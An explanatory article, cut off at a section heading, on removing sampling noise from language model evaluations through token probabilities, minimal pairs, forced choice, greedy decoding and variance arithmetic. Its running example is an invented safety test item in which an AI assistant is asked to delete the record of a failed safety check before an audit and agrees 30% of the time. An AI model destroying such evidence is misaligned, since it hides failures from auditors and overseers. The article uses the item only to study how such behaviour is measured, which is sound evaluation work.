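# Removing sampling noise from language model evaluations: token probabilities, minimal pairs, forced choice and greedy decoding

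## How a model's answer becomes a test score

A language model evaluation is a test for an AI system that generates text. A researcher gives the model a fixed set of prompts, records its answers and turns them into a score, such as the share of exam questions it gets right or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Developers use these scores to compare models and to decide whether one is fit for release. Lawmakers sometimes use them to decide whether a system needs its own rules.

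A model usually produces its answer by drawing words at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can refuse a request in one run and comply with it in the next, even with the same prompt and settings. Sampling noise is the variation in a score that comes from these draws. Evaluators can remove or reduce it by reading the probabilities directly, comparing two prompts or two texts that differ in a single detail, restricting the model to a list of answers, or making the model take the most likely word every time. But people mostly use models with random sampling switched on, so a steadier score can less accurately reflect what users get.

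### From a prompt to the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. A customer-support assistant has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model has condensed the conversation into two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), though a real model would use a far longer list. Training has given each token its own pair of numbers, and the pair for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the two pairs entry by entry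 and adding the products gives 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is that token's logit. The other three tokens have logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses. The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them sum to one. At T = 1 the model's learned distribution goes through unmodified, which is why *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of models at four temperatures, has it at one end of the scale. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens and higher ones spread it out, as the toy case shows:

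| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The same text, model and numerical conditions give the same logits and so the same probabilities. Chance enters only when the software picks a token. To sample, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. At T = 1, "look up the order" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637, so a draw of 0.50 selects it and a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate the case" instead. The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. An unusual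 early draw therefore changes the text that every later token depends on, as well as what happens to the customer in this example.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling one. It is also called temperature-zero decoding, because the probability concentrates on the top token as the temperature T approaches zero. T = 0 itself would mean dividing by zero, so software handles that setting separately by taking the top token. In an exact tie, it typically takes the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

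### The probability of a whole text

Many answers run to more than one token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of them conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of fractions soon gives a number too small for a computer to hold, so evaluators add logarithms instead:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁)

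An answer's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because they add more negative terms, so anyone who compares answers of different lengths has to decide whether and how to correct for length.

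An evaluator can score a model on a given answer without having the model generate any text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their widely used evaluation library does this. The evaluator appends the answer to the prompt and runs the combined text through the model once. The model returns logits for every position, and the evaluator uses them to get the log-probability of each answer token, then adds these up. The same pass also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced the answer, which is true if every answer token was the most probable one at its position.

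Sampling could not be used to estimate the probability of most sentences. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens, so a particular sequence would usually not appear in any feasible number of samples.

### One item and what each readout records

A readout is the rule that turns a model's output, or its probabilities, into a recorded answer or score. An invented test item shows how much the choice of readout matters. The prompt describes an AI assistant that manages a company's computers and a manager who wants the record of a failed safety check deleted before an audit. The model must say in one word whether it would delete the record, and it answers without writing out any reasoning first. At T = 1, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.70. The test records 1 for "Yes", the unwanted answer,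 and 0 for "No", so a higher score is worse.

An evaluator who takes one sample records either 0 or 1. In seven runs out of ten, the model appears to behave well on this item, and in the other three it appears not to. Each record is accurate for the answer the model gave, but neither is close to 0.30. Real safety tests have the same problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how often models switch between refusing and complying when a prompt is repeated, found that using a single response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

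With ten samples, the record is the fraction of "Yes" answers. If the model says "Yes" with probability 0.3, that fraction is exactly 0.3 about a quarter of the time and between 0.2 and 0.4 about 70% of the time. In roughly one run out of 35 it is 0, because the model says "No" all ten times. Current work commonly reports fractions like this. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), for example, used ten prompts for each behaviour, written with the help of another model. It sampled ten responses to each prompt, had a judge assess every response separately and reported the fraction that showed the behaviour.

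Reading the token probability gives 0.30, which is the item's expected score, or the average it would get over unlimited samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states the general rule that when the model answers in its first token, the expected score is the probability of the token that earns the point, and no sampling noise remains. Greedy decoding records 0 because "No" is the more likely token, and it would also record 0 if the probability of "Yes" were 0.02 or 0.49.

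| Readout | What it records | Does the number repeat exactly? | Does it describe sampled behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0 or 1 | No, unless the evaluator fixes the random seed | Only on average over many runs or items |
| Ten samples | A fraction, usually 0.2 to 0.4 | No, unless the evaluator fixes the random seed | Yes, approximately |
| Token probability | 0.30 | Yes, if the computation is identical | Yes, at the temperature of the probabilities |
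| Greedy decoding | 0 | Yes, if the computation is identical | No |

The last two columns of the table describe different properties, and confusing them causes problems. A number can repeat exactly and still describe sampled behaviour badly. This can happen with greedy decoding or with a fixed random seed. A seed is the starting value of the pseudo-random number generator, and with the same seed and an otherwise identical set-up, the software makes the same draws again. An evaluator who fixes the seed and takes one sample of the item above will get the same answer every time, perhaps a "Yes", but that answer is still only one draw. With ten fresh samples, the fraction of "Yes" answers changes from run to run, but it varies around the model's probability of answering "Yes".

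Exact repetition also requires an identical computation, which a hosted model does not always provide. Commercial services process requests from several users in batches. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a change in batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences shift the logits slightly. A token's probability might be 0.3001 one day and 0.2999 the next, which hardly matters. Such a small shift won't change a greedy answer unless the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

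### Where the methods came from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the detail under study, and asked speakers which of the two is acceptable. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to language models with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, including pairs like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so the test doesn't require asking the model a question. GPT-2, the best of the four models in the study, got 81.5% of the pairs right, against 88.6% for individual human raters. *CxMP* (2026), a newer collection of minimal pairs, also compares log-probabilities where they are available, but it asks GPT-5 directly which sentence is likelier because that model's probabilities were not accessible.

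Multiple-choice tests took a similar path. Early large models continued a text and were poor at following instructions, so a tester who asked for the letter of the right option could easily get something else. In 2020, the GPT-3 researchers described a way around this, which was to compute the log-probability of each possible answer and count the highest as the model's choice. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) used the same approach. Biderman and colleagues showed how much difference it could make with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model of that generation. The model scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but 26.5%, about what guessing would give, when the prompt laid out the options as in an exam. After looking at what the model wrote, they attributed the drop to its failure to follow the exam format.

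Forced choice, in which the respondent must pick one of the listed answers, comes from psychology. Gustav Fechner developed it in the nineteenth century to measure the senses. An observer has to say, for example, which of two places held a dim light, and cannot answer "I am not sure". Designers of personality questionnaires adopted the format in the 1940s, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* attributes its appeal to the hope that applicants would find it harder to fake. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, presents it as a possible remedy for other weaknesses of rating scales, such as respondents' habit of agreeing with everything or avoiding the extremes. Forced choice is useful for language models mainly because a model can express the same answer in many ways, and a short list of permitted answers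 lets a program do the marking.

### What a model tends to do and what it does in use

An evaluator may want to measure the example model's tendency, meaning how strongly it leans towards "Yes" on this prompt, or its behaviour in use, with a particular product's temperature, instructions and tools. The tendency is 0.30, but the behaviour in use depends on the product. The softmax formula gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.40 at a temperature of 2. Some products also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level and discards the rest. If that level is 0.6, "No" reaches it alone, so the product never outputs "Yes" for this prompt.

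If the product uses greedy decoding, the greedy score of 0 describes it correctly, at least for this exact wording. Miller allows for this case. He advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, but advises changing it when the goal is to study the model at the new temperature.

When a test and real use differ in temperature, the difference is easy to correct for with arithmetic if the answer is one word. Other differences are harder to correct for. Biderman and colleagues point out that popular knowledge tests resemble exam papers much more than anything people type into a model, and they doubt that we can learn much about realistic use from minimal-pair tests of social bias or multiple-choice tests of knowledge. A precise score of 0.30 on a one-word question about deleting records doesn't establish what the same model would do as an agent with access to the files and a long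 list of other tasks.

An engineer who wants to know whether a round of training has changed the model may only need to measure its tendency. Token probabilities show a fall from 0.30 to 0.20, while greedy decoding gives 0 both before and after. A company about to release the agent needs to know how it will behave in use. For this, Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeated runs under realistic conditions, reporting success rates and the spread between runs. They recommend reproducible runs for tracing the cause of a change or a failure.

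## How much noise there is to remove

One sample is an unreliable measure of how a model does on an item, but few tests have only one item. Over 200 items, lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel, so the average can be fairly accurate even though each item is scored 0 or 1. Before changing the readout, an evaluator should find out how much sampling noise is left in that average and how it compares with question noise, the variation from using these 200 items instead of 200 others of the same kind.

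### Splitting the variance

Miller treats the items in a test as a random draw from a very large pool of similar items. He writes the score on item i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the item's expected score and εᵢ is the sampling noise, which averages zero. On the record-deletion item, where x is 0.30, a sampled "Yes" has an ε of 0.70 and a sampled "No" has an ε of −0.30. The variance of ε on this item, σ², is 0.3 × 0.70² + 0.7 × 0.30² = 0.21. For any item that can only score 0 or 1, the variance is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is largest when the expected score is 0.5 and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

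Since ε averages zero on every item, whatever the item's expected score, it has no correlation with x, and the two variances add:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Var(x) measures how much expected scores differ from item to item, and it produces question noise. E[σ²] is the sampling variance of an average item, and it produces sampling noise. Taking K samples of each item and averaging them divides E[σ²] by K but leaves Var(x) alone. Averaging over n items then divides the whole sum by n:

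Var(test score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get over the whole pool. An interval extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score should contain the whole-pool score about 95% of the time.

More items reduce both kinds of noise, while more samples per item reduce only sampling noise. If the evaluator instead reads xᵢ from the token probabilities, every εᵢ is zero and the variance falls to Var(x)/n, the value that repeated sampling approaches as K grows. The formula leaves out other sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt.

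### A worked case

Suppose that expected scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the choice of items contributes a variance of Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Sampling contributes the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This is twice as much, and the total is 1/4. Miller uses this case to show what resampling can achieve, and the last column below applies it to a test of 200 items.

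| Readout | Var(x) + E[σ²]/K | Reduction in variance | Standard error with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample per item | 1/4 | none | 0.035 |
| 2 samples | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.029 |
| 4 samples | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| 6 samples | 1/9 | 5/9 | 0.024 |
| 10 samples | 1/10 | 3/5 | 0.022 |
| Token probabilities | 1/12 | 2/3 | 0.020 |

If the model scores 0.50, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57 with one sample per item and from 0.46 to 0.54 with token probabilities. Ten samples per item give nearly the same interval as token probabilities but require generating 2,000 answers. An evaluator using one sample per item would need 600 items to get an interval that narrow.

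### How the split differs between tests

When items score 0 or 1, the two components always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score over the pool. Two tests with the same average therefore have the same total noise with one sample per item, but they can divide it very differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a regression model to estimate the two components. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on individual questions about a table of data than on individual questions about whether an argument was valid, but their performance varied more between the table questions.

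Resampling helps little if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, and an automatic judge marked the 15,840 resulting programs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

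They measured how much repetition could help by dividing the variance with one run by the variance with unlimited runs, which gives 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x). In the evenly spread case above, this ratio is 3, and unlimited sampling would narrow the interval by 42%. In their data, the median ratio was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71, excluding two models with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ratio. They warn that a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise these figures.

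A safety test on which the model almost always refuses would probably look like this programming test, but a test made up of close calls would not. If all 200 items resembled the record-deletion item and had an expected score of exactly 0.30, Var(x) would be zero and sampling would account for all the noise in the score.

### When question noise matters

Whether question noise belongs in the error bar depends on the claim being made. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider class of similar questions. If a company only wants to know how a model does on the 200 prompts its product must handle, there is no wider pool and Var(x) drops out of the formula. In the evenly spread case, the standard error is then 0.029 with one sample per item, 0.009 with ten and zero with token probabilities.

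Most claims about a model's character are about a wider range of situations than the items tested. Someone who reports that a model covers up failed safety checks 30% of the time usually means in situations of that sort, and the items are only a sample of them. For a claim like this, the standard error with token probabilities is 0.020, even though the score is the same on every run.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no randomness in the models' answers. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets 52. If A can correctly answer half the questions in the pool, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a lead of two is no evidence that B is better.

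People who repeat runs often count every run as a separate observation, which gives the wrong interval. Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs of 99 problems into 495 results. Their interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about those 99.

The n in the formula also has to count independent items. Evaluators often produce a large test by writing a few scenarios and varying the names and details, and the variants may be nearly as alike as repeated samples of one item. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of a 100-problem test, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the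 problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Token probabilities would not remove this extra variation, because it comes from the choice of templates. The evaluator needs more templates, or at least an error bar that treats each template as a cluster. Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

The 1.96 rule can also fail on small tests. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

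### Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators often care less about a score than about a difference, for example between two models or between one model before and after a round of training. If the two models answer different items, the variances of their scores add. If they answer the same items, part of the question noise cancels, because an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The evaluator subtracts the scores item by item and computes the standard error of the differences, whose variance is

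Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In Miller's example, two models have evenly spread expected scores, read from token probabilities, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each model has a variance of 1/12, so the total variance without pairing is 1/6. Miller reports that pairing cuts this by a third, to 1/9, but that appears to be a slip. A correlation of 0.5 gives a covariance of 1/24, and subtracting it twice from 1/6 leaves 1/12, a cut of half. A cut of a third would correspond to a correlation of one third. The figures below use 1/12.

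Pairing does not reduce sampling noise, because the two models' draws are independent. With one sample per item, each model adds 1/6 of sampling variance, for a total of 1/3, while the question variance is 1/12. Sampling noise therefore accounts for four fifths of the variance, compared with two thirds for a single model's score.

| Readout, 200 items | Standard error of the difference, different items | Same items, paired |
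|---|---|---|
| 1 sample per item | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 10 samples per item | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Token probabilities | 0.029 | 0.020 |

Pairing alone barely reduces the standard error when there is one sample per item. Removing the sampling noise alone reduces it from 0.050 to 0.029, and doing both reduces it to 0.020.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest true difference that a test is likely to detect. Under the usual convention, the test should find a real difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For a paired comparison on 198 items, Miller puts the smallest detectable difference at 13.2 percentage points with one sample per item and 7.5 with ten. If the question variance is 1/12, these become 12.9 and 6.8 points, and using token probabilities lowers the figure to 5.7. To detect a change of three points, a safety team would need about 730 independent items even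 with no sampling noise.

### Measured noise in paired comparisons

The evenly spread case is an assumption, and Wang measured both kinds of noise in practice. He calls the noise from sampling answers "prediction noise" and the noise from the choice of questions "data noise". For each of many tests, he computed the paired differences between every pair of models and split their variance into these two parts. The analysis covers millions of graded answers.

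Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The gap was much wider in a comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). There, the standard error from data noise was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise. With one answer per task, the two runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

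Wang also applied this to HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for a model that solves about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

These results differ from those of the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, in which repetition helped so little, mostly because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and looked at the score of one model, where the whole spread in difficulty counts as question noise. Wang looked at differences between models, where much of that spread cancels, and found that prediction noise tended to dominate at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was the larger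 part of the total at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller part at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature partly because it can shift noise from predictions to questions without removing it.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is still unknown whether refusals or dishonest answers follow the same pattern. He also points out that with enough averaging, any consistent difference becomes statistically significant, even one between 60% and 61%. The same is true of token probabilities. Evaluators comparing two versions of a model should decide in advance how large a change would matter.

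### Scoring with a continuous measure

Model developers sometimes replace the share of correct answers with a measure computed from the log-probability of the correct answer. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this on 30 benchmarks with 375 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, bits-per-byte, is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better.

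They define noise as how much a score moves between successive checkpoints near the end of training, which is different from sampling noise. Signal is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, and they divide both quantities by the average score to make different measures comparable. They then checked whether a higher ratio of signal to noise led to better decisions. In one experiment, they used models that an earlier project had trained on 25 datasets. They ranked the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters and counted how many pairs of datasets came out in the same order with models of a billion parameters.

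| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

With the usual score, the small models predicted the order on the two mathematics tests about as well as chance. Across all the benchmarks, using bits-per-byte improved predictions of the order in 90.0% of cases. It also reduced the error in forecasting a large model's score from those of smaller models in 73.3% of cases. On SQuAD, a reading test, however, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

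The gains were largest on tasks that small models can't do at all. A model that solves almost no problems scores close to zero whatever its training data, but the probability it gives to the right answer can still rise. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger signal, so the ratios don't show how many samples per item the measure would save.

Bits-per-byte can also differ between models with the same expected score, because it is based on log-probabilities. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two items, and another gives it 0.9 on one item and 0.1 on the other. Both have an expected score of 0.5, but their average log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20. This difference may not matter to a developer choosing between datasets, but someone reporting how often a model misbehaves needs the probability itself.

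### Deciding whether more samples would do

An evaluator can estimate the sampling and question variances from a pilot of two or three samples per item, using the settings of the real test. With K samples per item, let p̂ be the fraction that score 1 on an item. The sampling variance v is the average over items of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The question variance q is the variance of p̂ across items, minus v/K to correct for the sampling noise in each p̂. When Wang left out the equivalent correction in a paired comparison with five samples per problem, his estimates of data noise were off by about 70%. For two models on the same items, v is the sum of their sampling variances, and q is the variance of the differences in p̂, minus v/K.

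The standard error with K samples is then √(1 + v/(qK)) times what token probabilities would give. To come within 5% of it, the evaluator needs about 10 × v/q samples per item:

| Case | v/q | Samples per item |
|---|---|---|
| One model, programming problems (Zhou and colleagues, median) | 0.34 | 4 |
| One model, evenly spread items | 2 | 20 |
| Two models, evenly spread items, correlation 0.5 | 4 | 40 |
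| Two finished models, MATH500 (Wang) | over 4 | over 40 |
| Two related training runs, SWE-bench Verified (Wang) | about 36 | about 350 |

If the evaluator can run that many samples, sampling is the better choice because it measures the behaviour directly and works for answers of any length. If not, and the answer is a single token, reading that token's probability gives the same expected score with one pass per item. For long answers, such as those in the last two rows, no single token's probability equals the expected score, so the evaluator has to take as many samples as the budget allows and report the wider error bar.

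When v/q is well below 1, neither option gains much and the money is better spent on new items. If items cost nothing to write, sampling as many items as possible once each gives the most precise score. For items that cost something, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of samples per item as √((v/q) × (cost of an item / cost of a sample)). If an item costs as much as 50 samples, this is 10 in the evenly spread case and about 4 for their median model. A small pilot estimates v/q only roughly, but they found that taking somewhat too many samples reduces precision only a little.

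If the claim concerns only the items in the test, the standard error is √(v/(nK)), which does not depend on q. The evaluator chooses a standard error small enough for the decision and solves for K. With 200 evenly spread items and a target standard error of 0.01, nine samples per item are enough.

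## Reading the answer from token probabilities

Token probabilities give the expected score for a one-word answer only if the evaluator reads the right tokens at the right place in the reply. Reading from the wrong place also produces a number with no sampling noise, so repeating the test won't reveal the mistake.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt and the chat template. A chat template is the set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Keep an exact record of both, including any solved examples in the prompt and their order. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the same 1,000 exam questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%.

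2. Find the position where the answer token falls. Have the model write out replies to a few dozen items and note which token carries the answer. It may not be the first. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Llama 2 chat models start their replies with a space token, and that Gemma 7B usually starts with "Answer:". This puts the answer letter in second place for Llama 2 and in third place for Gemma.

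3. List every token that spells each answer. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words with a space in front. The end of the prompt affects which of them the model uses. After "Answer:" the next token is usually " C", but if the prompt already ends with a space, it is usually "C". *Mind the Gap* (2025) is a study of this one choice in multiple-choice tests. No string on the list should be the beginning of another. The probability of "Yes" already includes that of "Yes, I would", and adding both would count the longer reply twice.

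4. Add up the probabilities of the tokens for each answer. These have to be probabilities, because adding log-probabilities would multiply them.

5. Record the probability on the options, which is the total for all the listed answers.

6. Divide each answer's probability by that total, so that the rescaled figures sum to one. Keep the original figures as well.

### A worked example

Take the record-deletion item again, this time with a model that doesn't always obey the instruction to answer in one word. At T = 1, its next-token probabilities are:

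| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.18 |
| " yes" | 0.03 |
| "No" | 0.42 |
| " no" | 0.07 |
| Everything else | 0.30 |

The probabilities of the two spellings of "Yes" add up to 0.21 and those of the two spellings of "No" to 0.49, so the total probability of the options is 0.70. The raw rate of "Yes" is 0.21, and the rescaled rate is 0.21/0.70 = 0.30.

The raw rate is the share of all replies that start with "Yes" when the model is sampled at T = 1, which is 21% here. To compare only the two answers, the rescaled rate gives the share of "Yes" among replies that start with "Yes" or "No", which is 30%. An evaluator who sampled many replies and discarded those that started with anything else would get the same 30%.

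Reporting 0.30 as the rate at which the model agrees to delete the record assumes that the remaining replies also split 30 to 70, and there is rarely a reason to think so. The model agrees 21% of the time if those replies all refuse to discuss the matter, and 51% of the time if they all begin "Sure, I'll delete it". The evaluator can narrow this range by sampling a few continuations after the most likely of the other tokens, such as "I" or "Sure".

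This range widens as the total probability on the options falls, and the rescaled rate doesn't show this. A model that gives "Yes" 0.003 and "No" 0.007 also has a rescaled rate of 0.30, but that figure describes only 1% of its replies. A total this low often means that the evaluator is reading the wrong position or has missed a common spelling.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that unlisted replies can't change the top answer if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. In one of their examples, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35 and everything else has 0.10. Even if all of the 0.10 were other words for "puddle", its total would be 0.45 and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the record-deletion example, the gap is 0.28 and the other replies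 have 0.30, so unlisted ways of agreeing could narrowly overturn the "No".

A high probability on the answer options is less informative than a low one. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Showing the models the options without the questions raised the average probability on the options from about zero to 67%, and adding the questions raised it by only about three more points. This probability therefore mostly measures whether the model is following the answer format. For one early GPT-3 model, accuracy fell as the probability on the options rose.

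### Interfaces that return only the top tokens

Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Suppose the interface in the example returns five: "No" at 0.42, "Yes" at 0.18, "I" at 0.12, " no" at 0.07 and "Sure" at 0.05. Because " yes", at 0.03, is missing, the evaluator gets a raw rate of 0.18 instead of 0.21 and a rescaled rate of 0.27 instead of 0.30. The error tends to understate the less likely answer, because its less common spellings are the first to be left out.

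The list does limit the size of the error. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one returned, so " yes" has a probability of at most 0.05, and the raw rate lies between 0.18 and 0.23. If several spellings are missing, the limit applies to each.

With a longer list, the loss is often negligible. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, used an OpenAI interface that returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and the answer labels were consistently among them. In newer models, the 20th token can be extremely unlikely. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured the probabilities of the first token in replies to school mathematics problems from Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model. The most likely token had an average probability of 0.995, and the 20th had about 0.0000003. Leaving out an answer less likely than that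 makes a negligible difference to a rate of 0.30. But if a very rare answer isn't on the list, an evaluator can't use the list to find out whether training has made it even rarer.

### Scoring whole answers

When the possible answers are phrases or sentences, the evaluator compares their summed log-probabilities. This requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to its evaluation software, specifies an endpoint that continues raw text, rather than a chat endpoint, and that can return the input with its log-probabilities. The evaluator then has to identify which tokens belong to the answer. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing the question and answer separately may produce different tokens from tokenizing them together. Their library reduces this problem by moving any space at the end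 of the prompt to the start of the answer.

Summing token log-probabilities favours short answers, so evaluators often divide the sum by the number of tokens or bytes. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", to account for how common the phrase is in general. These corrections can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model chooses between "Delete it", with two tokens and nine bytes, and "No, keep it", with four tokens and eleven bytes. Their log-probabilities are −4.0 and −6.0 after the real prompt, and −9.0 and −12.5 after the neutral one. The sum and the per-byte score favour "Delete it", but the per-token score and the neutral-prompt correction favour "No, keep it".

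| Scoring rule | "Delete it" | "No, keep it" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −6.0 | "Delete it" |
| Sum divided by tokens | −2.0 | −1.5 | "No, keep it" |
| Sum divided by bytes | −0.44 | −0.55 | "Delete it" |
| Sum minus neutral-prompt sum | 5.0 | 6.5 | "No, keep it" |

Every row uses the same model, but the model appears willing to destroy evidence under two of the rules and not under the other two.

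Only the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Here the sums imply that the model would write "Delete it" 1.8% of the time and "No, keep it" 0.25% of the time. If these are the only two answers on the list, the rescaled rate of "Delete it" is 88%. Treating the per-token scores as log-probabilities and rescaling them would give 38%, which doesn't describe how often the model writes anything. The corrected scores are useful for ranking answers but not for estimating rates.

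Even the 88% covers only these exact wordings, which together make up about 2% of replies. The model would mostly agree or decline in other words, so we still need sampling to make claims about free text.

Length correction is still standard for tests of knowledge. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 1,500 university mathematics questions and divided each answer's score by its number of tokens, to avoid favouring a short answer like "(0,0)" over one like "no stationary points". They couldn't get probabilities from closed models, so they marked those models' generated answers. The best open model scored 89.4% and GPT-5 scored 90.6%, but the 1.2-point gap is hard to interpret because the two scores were measured in different ways.

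Dividing by bytes makes it easier to compare models, because two models may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens. The result still isn't a probability, and as the table shows, dividing by bytes can select a different answer than dividing by tokens.

### Answers that compete with their own synonyms

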